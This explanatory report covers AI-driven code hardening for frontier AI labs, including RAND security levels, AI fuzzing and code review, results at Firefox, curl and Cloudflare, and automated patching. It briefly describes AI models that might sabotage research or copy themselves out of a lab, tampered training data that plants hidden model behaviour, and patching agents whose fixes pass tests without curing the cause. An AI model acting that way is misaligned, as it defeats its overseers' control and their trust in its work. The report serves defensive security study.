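# Can AI-driven code hardening secure the infrastructure that frontier AI labs depend on?

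## What frontier labs need to protect, and from whom

Code hardening means changing software so that it has fewer vulnerabilities, or so that the remaining ones are harder to exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's owner did not allow. Programmers have long hardened code by hand, which is slow, and a lot of old software has never been thoroughly checked. AI models can now do much of this work. They can search code for vulnerabilities, write fixes, translate old programs into safer languages and help prove programs correct.

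Frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of the day, keep extremely valuable files on computers that run millions of lines of code, much of it written by people outside the lab. Whether hardening that code would make the files safe depends on what a lab has to lose and who is trying to take it.

### Weights, clusters and dependencies

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and whoever copies them can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) singled them out in *Securing AI Model Weights* because they contain the results of everything expensive about training, including the computing time, the data and the improvements in method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. RAND estimated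 that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that the thief can then strip out the safety training. Labs cannot recall stolen copies, and RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

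A training cluster is the set of linked accelerators (chips specialised for AI), servers, network and storage on which a lab trains a model. Theft matters here too, because during training the cluster holds the weights and code that contains the lab's methods. Those methods are worth a lot. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Thiergart noted that some of these secrets fit into a couple of lines of code, so a cap on how much data can leave the building does little to protect them.

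An attacker may prefer to sabotage a lab's assets rather than steal them. Tampering with training data or code can plant hidden behaviour in a model or make it perform worse. Thiergart warned of slow sabotage that is very hard to detect and uses up a lab's resources while the model underperforms. Thiergart also argued that once AI systems do much of the research, a lab delayed by sabotage might never catch up with its rival, though nobody knows whether it would take a delay of days, weeks or months. RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not sabotage. Anthropic (2026), the lab that makes the Claude models, has since listed both theft and malicious modification of a model's weights as critical safety incidents in its *Advanced AI Framework*.

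Critical dependencies are programs that a lab's systems cannot do without and that are mostly maintained by others, such as operating systems, encryption libraries, and the drivers that control the chips. RAND distinguishes flaws peculiar to one target from flaws in software that nearly everyone uses. Flaws in widely used software are harder to find, but a state will spend heavily to find one because it works against many targets. The WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers across 150 countries, and the NotPetya attack cost its victims an estimated $10 billion or more. Neither was aimed at an AI lab, but a lab can inherit this kind of flaw through no mistake of its own and may have to wait for someone else to repair it.

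### How a vulnerability becomes an exploit

Heartbleed, a vulnerability made public in 2014, is a typical example. It was in OpenSSL, a library that a large share of web servers use to encrypt their connections. To check that a connection was still alive, a browser could send the server a short piece of text and a number giving the text's length, and the server would send the text back. The code never checked that the number matched the text. An attacker who sent one word but claimed it was thousands of characters long got back the word plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

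The missing check was the vulnerability. A program that used it to collect other people's secrets was an exploit. The patch, the code change that removed the vulnerability, made the server compare the number with the text's real length and ignore the message if they differed.

A patch protects only the machines that run it. Attackers reportedly used Heartbleed for months while it was still a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. RAND notes that it did much of its damage after it became public, because so many systems stayed vulnerable long after the patch was out. The break-in at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's own computer, and a patch for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

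### Four ways to harden code

AI-assisted fuzzing and code review are ways to find vulnerabilities. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it misbehave. An AI model can set up those runs, and it can also read the code directly, as a human reviewer would. In automated patching, a model writes a fix for a vulnerability, then runs tests to check whether the flaw is gone and the program still works.

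Memory-safe rewriting translates old C and C++ code into a language such as Rust, which, unlike C and C++, prevents programs by default from reading or writing memory they should not touch. Formal verification produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must do.

Fuzzing and patching remove vulnerabilities one at a time. The Heartbleed patch fixed Heartbleed but not any other missing length checks in OpenSSL. Rewriting code in Rust can address a whole class of vulnerabilities. If the same server code had been in ordinary Rust, the attempt to read past the end of the message would have stopped with an error, and so would every similar attempt elsewhere in the program. But a memory-safe program can still give the model weights to anyone who requests them. Formal verification can rule out that sort of error too,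 but only if the specification forbids it and the things the proof relies on (the hardware, the compiler, the proof checker) are sound.

Whether a lab can rely on removing vulnerabilities one at a time, rather than whole classes of them, depends on the attacker. RAND counted almost 30,000 vulnerabilities of the highest severity reported over a decade. In OpenSSL alone, maintainers had reported 21 high-severity ones in nine years. Amateurs mostly use published flaws against machines whose owners have not updated them, so prompt patching keeps amateurs out. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several unreported vulnerabilities at any time. Against them, the number of vulnerabilities a defender has removed is a poor measure of security, because one usable vulnerability can be enough for an attack and the defender cannot know how many are left. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd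 to the effect that, with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that the amount of exposed code matters more than any particular bug. A defender can respond by removing a whole class of vulnerabilities or, where possible, by deleting code, which takes less work.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Whether a defence is strong enough depends on who is attacking. Labs and their critics now use terms from a 2024 RAND study to describe this. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the attacker's staff, time, money and prior access. Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the category with the same number.

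| Attacker | Size of the operation | Head start | What the matching level means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | None | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | SL2: likely thwarts most such efforts |
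| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: likely thwarts most of these operations |
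| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of these operations |

The wording weakens from "likely" to "could plausibly be claimed" at the top of the scale, where the experts also agreed less. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL2 is therefore fairly definite, but for SL5 it would rest on judgement even if a lab had met every requirement.

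The budgets cover a single operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. RAND warns that a common measure of a defence, the price of breaking it (say, $500,000 for a working attack on a web browser), is misleading when the attacker is a state. A state that has already paid for the capability can use it again at little extra cost. This is part of why patching is valuable, since a patch to widely used software may spoil a tool that a state was relying on for many operations. The leading states can also mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so a defence that usually works will face many attempts.

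In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, one of the RAND study's authors, expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with modest resources. If they do, a table that measures attackers in people and dollars will understate what some of them are capable of. Ten people with good models might do work that took a hundred in 2024.

Every security level includes some form of code hardening. SL1 to SL3 call for increasingly frequent software updates, and SL3 adds that any program handling the weights should contain as little third-party code as possible. At SL4, the lab's security team must be able to discover zero-days itself. SL5 calls for a continuous search for them and for formal verification of key hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 facilities that run finished models, relies on formal methods for the components whose correctness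 matters most. But hardened code can be necessary for a level and still fall far short of meeting it, because every level also includes guards, staff checks and access controls. RAND stresses that extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another.

A level also applies to a specific asset, so one company can have different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scale to research know-how, give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. By the same reasoning, a high level for protecting weights against theft doesn't show how well a lab could protect a training run from sabotage.

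### The strongest attacker

The bottom row of the table has since become a design target. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from frontier labs, data-centre companies and government. The draft uses RAND's OC5 figures unchanged for the strongest attacker it considers, which is comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of state infrastructure.

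The list of things this attacker might want has changed. The draft aims to protect confidentiality (nobody reads what they should not), integrity (nobody alters what they should not) and availability (systems keep running), so it covers sabotage as well as theft. It extends protection from weights to research software, the data going into models and their outputs. It focuses mainly on a lab close to fully automating AI research, when a rival state has reason to steal the models or, failing that, to stop the lab from using them. The draft also counts AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as insider threats, although it has no measures specific to them yet.

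RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to reach it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

### Where the labs stand

Most large developers have written policies on protecting model weights. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that protecting weights was a common element. Labs say less often and less precisely which attackers they can stop today. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported security in line with SL2, the level its framework recommended at the time, and xAI said its measures would prevent theft by a motivated attacker without state backing.

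Anthropic has published the most detail. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the "ASL-3" protections that Anthropic put into force in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Under that year's policy, the security half of the standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, but that same month Anthropic extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and to state-compromised insiders. RAND puts insiders in OC3, so a lab could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

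In a February 2026 passage of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic hopes and expects that its measures will keep it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but adds that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The passage names no RAND security level. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for the whole industry once models can stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, and says that the company cannot commit to this on its own. Its earlier policy had promised a pause if the required protections were not ready in time. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company's reason for the change was that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them,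 since otherwise the careful lab falls behind.

The roadmap shows that the engineering is still unsettled. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that networks cut off from the outside world were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security, though without matching physical protection, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It is due to harden its internal systems broadly by 1 July 2027, and will have succeeded if it makes a strong majority of the improvements on a list.

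Outsiders' estimates of frontier labs' security are roughly a level higher than they were in early 2025. On 30 May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. He thought the most advanced labs perhaps had a few SL4 measures and some labs were well below the rest. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from around May 2026, put frontier companies broadly at SL3 and noted that Anthropic had some SL4-type controls, including a rule that computers run only approved programs. These are informed guesses by people who talk to the labs or read their documents closely, and no lab has published an audit that would confirm or refute them.

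The essay also lists lapses that seem to conflict with its own estimate. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Weeks earlier, a misconfigured publishing system had revealed the model's existence, and a mistaken release had exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Better code would probably not have prevented any of the three Anthropic incidents.

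### What counts as securing a lab

A claim that some hardening method "secures" a frontier lab can be checked only if it specifies which attackers the method stops, on which asset, and by when. Patching an encryption library within days of a flaw's discovery might keep OC2 attackers out of a training cluster but make no difference to an OC5 team that knows of three other flaws. A proof about the small program that guards the weights might hold up even against that team at that one point of entry, but do nothing to protect the training data. A method that stops the right attackers on the right asset can still arrive too late. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of top research teams, or dramatically speed it up, as soon as early 2027. Its own hardening goal is due that July, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

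## How AI finds vulnerabilities with fuzzing and code review

Fuzzers were finding vulnerabilities long before language models could read code, and AI systems now use them as tools. Coverage-guided fuzzers, the most widely used kind, can try thousands of inputs a second. They track which parts of the program each input reaches and use this to choose the next inputs.

### The fuzzing loop

A programmer first has to write a harness, a short piece of code that takes a block of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to the function under test. For the OpenSSL function that contained the Heartbleed bug, a harness would set up a connection and deliver the bytes as if a browser had sent them. The programmer usually adds a few valid inputs as starting examples.

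The fuzzer then mutates these examples by flipping bits, deleting or repeating a chunk, replacing a number with a very large one, or splicing two inputs together. The program rejects most of the results within its first few lines of code.

Fuzzing works better than guessing because it tracks coverage, or which parts of the code have run. When a programmer builds software for fuzzing, the compiler inserts a counter at every branch, a point where the code can go one way or another. After each run, the fuzzer checks the counters. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps the input and mutates it further. Otherwise, it discards the input.

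Suppose a file format starts with a fixed four-byte marker, and the program checks the marker one byte at a time. A random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. When a coverage-guided fuzzer gets the first byte right, it reaches a new branch, keeps that input and starts on the second byte. At 256 tries per byte on average, it needs only about a thousand tries if it always changes the right byte, and more in practice because it also changes other bytes. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, getting only some of them right doesn't reach a new branch, so the fuzzer needs other techniques, such as copying the expected value out of the comparison.

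The last part is the sanitizer, which is needed because many memory errors, including Heartbleed, don't cause a crash. A common sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, adds a check before each read and write. It puts forbidden zones around every block of memory and keeps a block off limits for a while after the program releases it. The program then stops as soon as it reads past the end of a block or uses one it has already released (a use-after-free). The checks make the program run at roughly half speed, but they turn a silent error into a crash that the fuzzer can record with the input that caused it.

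### What fuzzing misses

A fuzzer cannot find a flaw in code it never runs. It may never run some code because nobody wrote a harness for it, because the code needs hardware the test machine lacks, or because the code comes after a checksum that random changes always break.

Code that runs during fuzzing may still be poorly tested, because coverage records only that a line ran, not which values went through it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a flaw that fuzzers had missed for years, which appeared only when a web page contained a table with more than 65,535 rows. A table with three rows probably runs much of the same code, so coverage did little to steer fuzzers toward a huge one.

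A fuzzer also detects a flaw only if it produces a symptom, such as a crash. A server that gives a file to someone with no right to see it does not crash, and a sanitizer does not check who is supposed to have access. Fuzzing therefore fails to find most logic errors and missing permission checks, although a missing permission check on the server that stores a lab's model weights could be as damaging as any memory error. AI-driven fuzzers have the same limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they find only specific types of vulnerabilities, and that some flaws appear only when an application interacts with other systems.

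### What language models add

Traditional fuzzing takes a lot of expert work to set up and interpret, and a model can do much of it. In the process CSET describes, the model analyzes a software library, writes harnesses for its public functions, creates initial inputs, runs the fuzzer and interprets the crashes. It then uses the results to improve the next round. Teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, also combined models with fuzzers.

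Models can also look for errors by reading the code. Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations on phones, cars and servers, has used many tools that do this. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) lists what they can do that older analysers could not. They can detect where the code doesn't match its comments or departs from the internet protocols that curl implements. They can also draw on information about how other libraries are meant to be used, and check code for platforms on which the curl team cannot run its usual analysers.

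Reading code can reveal flaws that don't cause a crash. Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard (2026) lists a complete bypass of the login check in the chat server Rocket.Chat, and a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long jobs, that let users of one workspace tamper with or delete jobs in another. Neither is a memory error. The dashboard also lists flaws in programs closer to what a training cluster might run, such as the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Firecracker, which keeps virtual machines apart on shared servers.

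Stenberg says these tools have found new instances of familiar errors in curl, but no new kinds of vulnerability. CSET considers the tools well suited to this work because most vulnerabilities reported each year are variants of known patterns, and finding variants is largely large-scale pattern matching. Most flaws that matter to a defender are such variants, although a state with a thousand specialists might know of patterns that appear in no public data.

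A model that only reads code can describe a convincing bug that doesn't exist. Mozilla tried having GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code, but they raised too many false alarms to be used widely. This changed when Mozilla let the model run the code. Its later system tells the model that a given part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case that triggers it. The model forms a guess, writes an input, runs the browser on it and tries again if nothing happens. If it can't produce a working test case, the system drops the claim.

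Anthropic's researchers call the checking tool a task verifier. AddressSanitizer works well as one for memory errors because its results are almost unambiguous. A missing permission check is harder to verify automatically, since somebody first has to decide what the permissions should be. This may partly explain why memory errors are so common among the flaws AI finds. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, by the security company Securin, analyzed 185 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities found by AI and classed about half as memory corruption, compared with 18% of all vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026. Injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's data as commands, made up 4% of the AI-found group and 23% of the 2026 catalogue. Among the vulnerabilities that attackers had weaponized that year, injection was three times as common as memory corruption.

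### The Firefox results

Firefox is a hard test because Mozilla and outside researchers have fuzzed it heavily for years. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large trial, which began as a benchmark. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to rediscover old vulnerabilities in old versions of the browser. The model reproduced a high percentage of them, but the team couldn't rule out that descriptions of some were in its training data, so it moved to the current version, where any vulnerability the model found would have to be new.

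Anthropic's team started with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free bug, which three Anthropic researchers confirmed. While they checked and submitted it, the model found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla then asked the team to submit all the crashes in bulk, including those that might have nothing to do with security. Over two weeks the model scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and the team submitted 112 reports. Twenty-two were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. The other 90 reports were not simply false alarms, because Mozilla had asked for unfiltered crashes.

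Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. It ran many copies in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each searching one file, and added steps to remove duplicates and pass results to engineers. The system used Opus 4.6 at first and later an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with a typical 20 to 30 a month during 2025.

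Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, presents the 271 vulnerabilities as more than ten times what Opus 4.6 had found. The counts are accurate, but they don't come from a controlled comparison of the two models. A small Anthropic team ran the Opus 4.6 effort for two weeks, while Mozilla ran the Mythos Preview effort with a system its engineers had been tuning since February. Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved techniques, but has not published how much each contributed. Before the switch to Mythos Preview, Mozilla's system had already found many previously unknown vulnerabilities using Opus 4.6.

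Mozilla rates a bug as high if it has certain symptoms, such as an AddressSanitizer report of a use-after-free, and ordinary browsing could trigger it. Mozilla generally does not build an exploit, so a high rating also doesn't mean that anyone could break into Firefox with the bug. An attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs, because Firefox runs the code from each site inside a sandbox, a restricted process that cannot reach the rest of the computer. Some of the newly found bugs were in the sandbox itself, where fuzzers do badly. Others were very old, including one that had been in the code for 20 years.

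The logs also recorded where the model failed. Outside researchers had earlier escaped the sandbox several times by altering shared objects that privileged code relied on. Mozilla changed the design to prevent such alterations by default, rather than fixing each case. The model tried this route many times without success. This is direct evidence that removing a whole class of flaws holds up better than fixing them one at a time, and it comes from one of the most intensive AI searches publicly described.

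### Cloudflare and Google

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, ran Mythos Preview on its own systems. According to Anthropic's May update, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. SecurityBrief UK's *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare* (2026) reports that the test covered more than 50 code repositories, some internal and some open source. The test matters for AI labs because it involved a company's live private infrastructure, which outside researchers normally cannot inspect. But the comparison with human testers is one team's judgement, without published figures to support it.

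The broadest data come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which compares vulnerabilities that AI probably found with others disclosed in 2026. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 50% of the AI-found vulnerabilities and 26% of the others allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network. Google also rated 58% of the AI-found group as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others.

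That leaves about 3% above medium in both groups, so the AI-found vulnerabilities are worse on average because fewer are trivial. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes a Google analyst on the company's standard for that top group: a high-risk flaw must have a direct impact without major obstacles, and attackers can usually exploit it reliably and on a wide scale.

Google thinks the flaws AI finds tend to be worse largely because researchers aim their agents at critical infrastructure, and it does not conclude that AI is inherently more likely to find severe ones. It also thinks public records undercount the flaws found with AI, since people don't have to disclose that they used a model. Nobody knows whether the undisclosed cases resemble the disclosed ones.

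### How many findings are real

Anthropic scans open-source software with its own models and publishes running totals. By 2 November 2026 it had 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced, before anyone checks it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, which gives Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2%.

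Cornelißen (2026) calculates in *Glasswing* that only about 17% of the findings have been reviewed. The rate does not apply to the rest, and the reviewed findings may not be typical because Anthropic prioritizes those that look critical or high in severity. The definition is also generous, since it includes already reported bugs and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because normal use never reaches the code. Anthropic attributes this to the firms finishing their reviews before the maintainers have given an opinion. It calls the rate one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though that number is far smaller so far.

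VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how the true-positive rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while Anthropic withdrew 419 findings and marked more than 1,600 as duplicates. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the same bugs first. But in Anthropic's records, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Duplicates inflate the totals, but they don't show that any bug was false. VulnCheck is more convincing when it says that a high true-positive rate can coexist with many findings that maintainers consider unimportant.

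Claude models often rate vulnerabilities as more severe than human reviewers do. By May 2026, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as that severe. Maintainers have been harsher. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Garrity does not give the number of findings, and maintainers usually publish a rating only when they issue a security advisory, so the gap could be different in a larger sample.

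Maintainers have information that a model reading one file may lack, such as whether an attacker can reach the code and what the project promises its users. Garrity also suspects that Anthropic used a generic prompt to get severity ratings. Still, an AI lab can't safely adopt the maintainers' ratings unchanged. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity flaws into a more serious attack, and a state team with a year to work could do the same. A flaw that is minor for most of a program's users might be a necessary step in an attack on a lab.

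### What happened at curl

Among projects that have received vulnerability reports from AI scans, curl's experience is the best documented. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of C and sent Stenberg a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also listed about twenty bugs not labeled as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of them were false alarms.

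Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but he considers AI code review significantly better than any traditional analyser. Other AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview was therefore searching code in which other models had already found the easier bugs.

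On 5 November 2026, curl received a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. When 34 of the reports were public, VulnCheck found that curl had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Stenberg later gave an initial verdict on all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described.

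So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only five of those problems were vulnerabilities. Claude had not exaggerated the severity much in this case, since it had rated 44 of the reports low and one medium. The disagreement was about whether such small problems count as vulnerabilities, and curl had recently decided to be stricter about that. Anyone can check curl's verdicts, because the project now handles low- and medium-severity reports in public, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

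Much of the gap between curl's 11% confirmation rate and Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate comes from what each side counts. The code also matters, because curl is one of the most thoroughly tested C programs and its remaining flaws are likely to be minor or well hidden. A neglected driver or internal tool at a lab would probably yield more serious ones.

### Why a count does not show how many remain

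A true-positive rate measures precision, the share of reported findings that are real. To judge whether its software is safe, a lab needs recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that the search found, but it can't calculate this without knowing how many vulnerabilities exist. Testing a model on known flaws, as Anthropic did with old Firefox vulnerabilities, gives only a rough estimate of recall because the model's training data may have described them. Such a test also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, which are the ones a capable attacker would use.

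CSET also points to a theoretical obstacle, Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it can reach an exploitable state. People can still prove things about particular programs, but a search that finds no vulnerabilities doesn't prove that there are none.

A low vulnerability count can be misleading, as it was for curl. Five months after the scan that found only one low-severity vulnerability, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release that would fix 22, including only the third high-severity vulnerability since 2021. Some may have been introduced in code written after May, but probably not all. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 published in the project's entire history up to May.

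A high count is just as ambiguous. The 271 fixes in Firefox could mean that Mozilla has removed most of the bugs, or that thousands more remain for a better model to find. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calling the defects "finite" and saying defenders can "finally find them all". A few weeks later, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, though they were pleased with the trend.

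### Does finding vulnerabilities use them up?

Security researchers were debating whether finding vulnerabilities is worthwhile long before they used AI to do it. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) examined vulnerabilities reported in several widely used operating systems and found no clear sign that the rate of discovery fell as the systems aged. If that is because many vulnerabilities remain, removing a few barely helps. Publishing them also helps attackers target unpatched machines, so Rescorla doubted that the search was worthwhile.

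Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They found strong statistical evidence that, over time, people reported fewer of the vulnerabilities that were already in the code when that period began. The decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for those flaws. OpenBSD's developers also care more about security than most, so its record may not carry over to ordinary software.

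RAND's 2017 study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined the question from the attacker's side, using data on more than 200 zero-day exploits, most of them unknown to the public. The exploits and the vulnerabilities behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a stockpile. Defenders and attackers were mostly finding different bugs, so the defenders' work rarely disabled an attacker's exploits.

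A calculation shows why this overlap matters. Suppose an attacker holds five zero-days in a program, and the defender fixes 90% of all its vulnerabilities, independently of which ones the attacker holds. The chance that at least one of the five survives is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the defender fixes 99%, the chance drops to about 5%. A defender who knows only that it has fixed 271 vulnerabilities can't tell whether that is 90% or 99% of the total.

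AI might change the outcome in two ways. It makes searching so much cheaper that defenders could get through a far larger share of the existing flaws. All three older studies used data from a time when skilled people did the searching. AI may also increase the overlap between what different searchers find, because many people now point similar models at the same code. Garrity found 18 cases in Anthropic's records in which somebody had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Stenberg thinks that if curl hadn't asked for its November scan, others would probably have found and reported the same problems.

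This is a good reason to expect depletion to work against attackers who use the same models as everyone else. The argument is weaker for the strongest states, whose stockpiles may come from private methods and years of work on targets that few others study. No one has repeated RAND's measurement since AI search became common, so the current rate of overlap with such stockpiles is unknown. Some code changes also introduce new bugs, and curl's developers alone merge about ten changes a day. A vulnerability that a defender has found also remains exploitable until someone writes a working patch.

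## How AI writes and tests patches

Writing a security patch is often a small job once somebody understands the fault. Many patches for memory errors add a single check. The harder work is finding the right place for the check and making sure the program still does everything its users need. AI models can now produce a candidate patch within an hour for a few dollars, which is why much of the recent research measures how many of those patches are correct.

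### From a crash to a patch

Automated patching usually starts with an input that makes the program misbehave, often one that a fuzzer found. The patching system reruns the program on that input to confirm the fault and saves the sanitizer's report. The report shows the line where the program stopped and the stack trace, which is the chain of function calls that led there.

The model then looks for the cause by searching the code, tracing bad values back from the crash and, in some systems, running the program in a debugger. It proposes a change, and the system rebuilds the program, reruns the input that caused the crash to see whether the fault is gone, and runs the project's tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. If everything passes, the system submits the patch for review.

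*SoK*, a systematic study of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that all seven finalists used some version of this loop. Four of the systems diagnosed the cause in a separate step before writing any code. Three asked a model to judge the finished patch, and two briefly fuzzed the patched program to look for crashes the patch had missed.

*PatchIsland* (2026), which describes another such system, calls a patch "plausible" if it passes the automatic checks. A plausible patch may still be wrong, because testing for correctness automatically is extremely difficult in large programs.

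### Why a plausible patch can be wrong

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a typical case in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. mruby compiles a program into simple instructions and runs them on a virtual machine. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single array, but a wrong number in one condition meant it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine treated them as packed and used an ordinary value as if it were the address of an array, so the compiler's mistake caused a crash in the virtual machine.

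mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash. The original input stopped crashing, so the patch passed. But other routines in the virtual machine read arguments the same way, and they could still crash. And if the first argument happened to be a real array, the new check let it through and the program carried on with the wrong data, without any error.

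Agents tend to focus on the crash site because the sanitizer's report points there. Shen and colleagues studied 92 vulnerabilities whose official fix was outside the stack trace. In 64% of them, OpenAI's coding agent Codex changed a function on the stack trace, and its patch still stopped the original crash.

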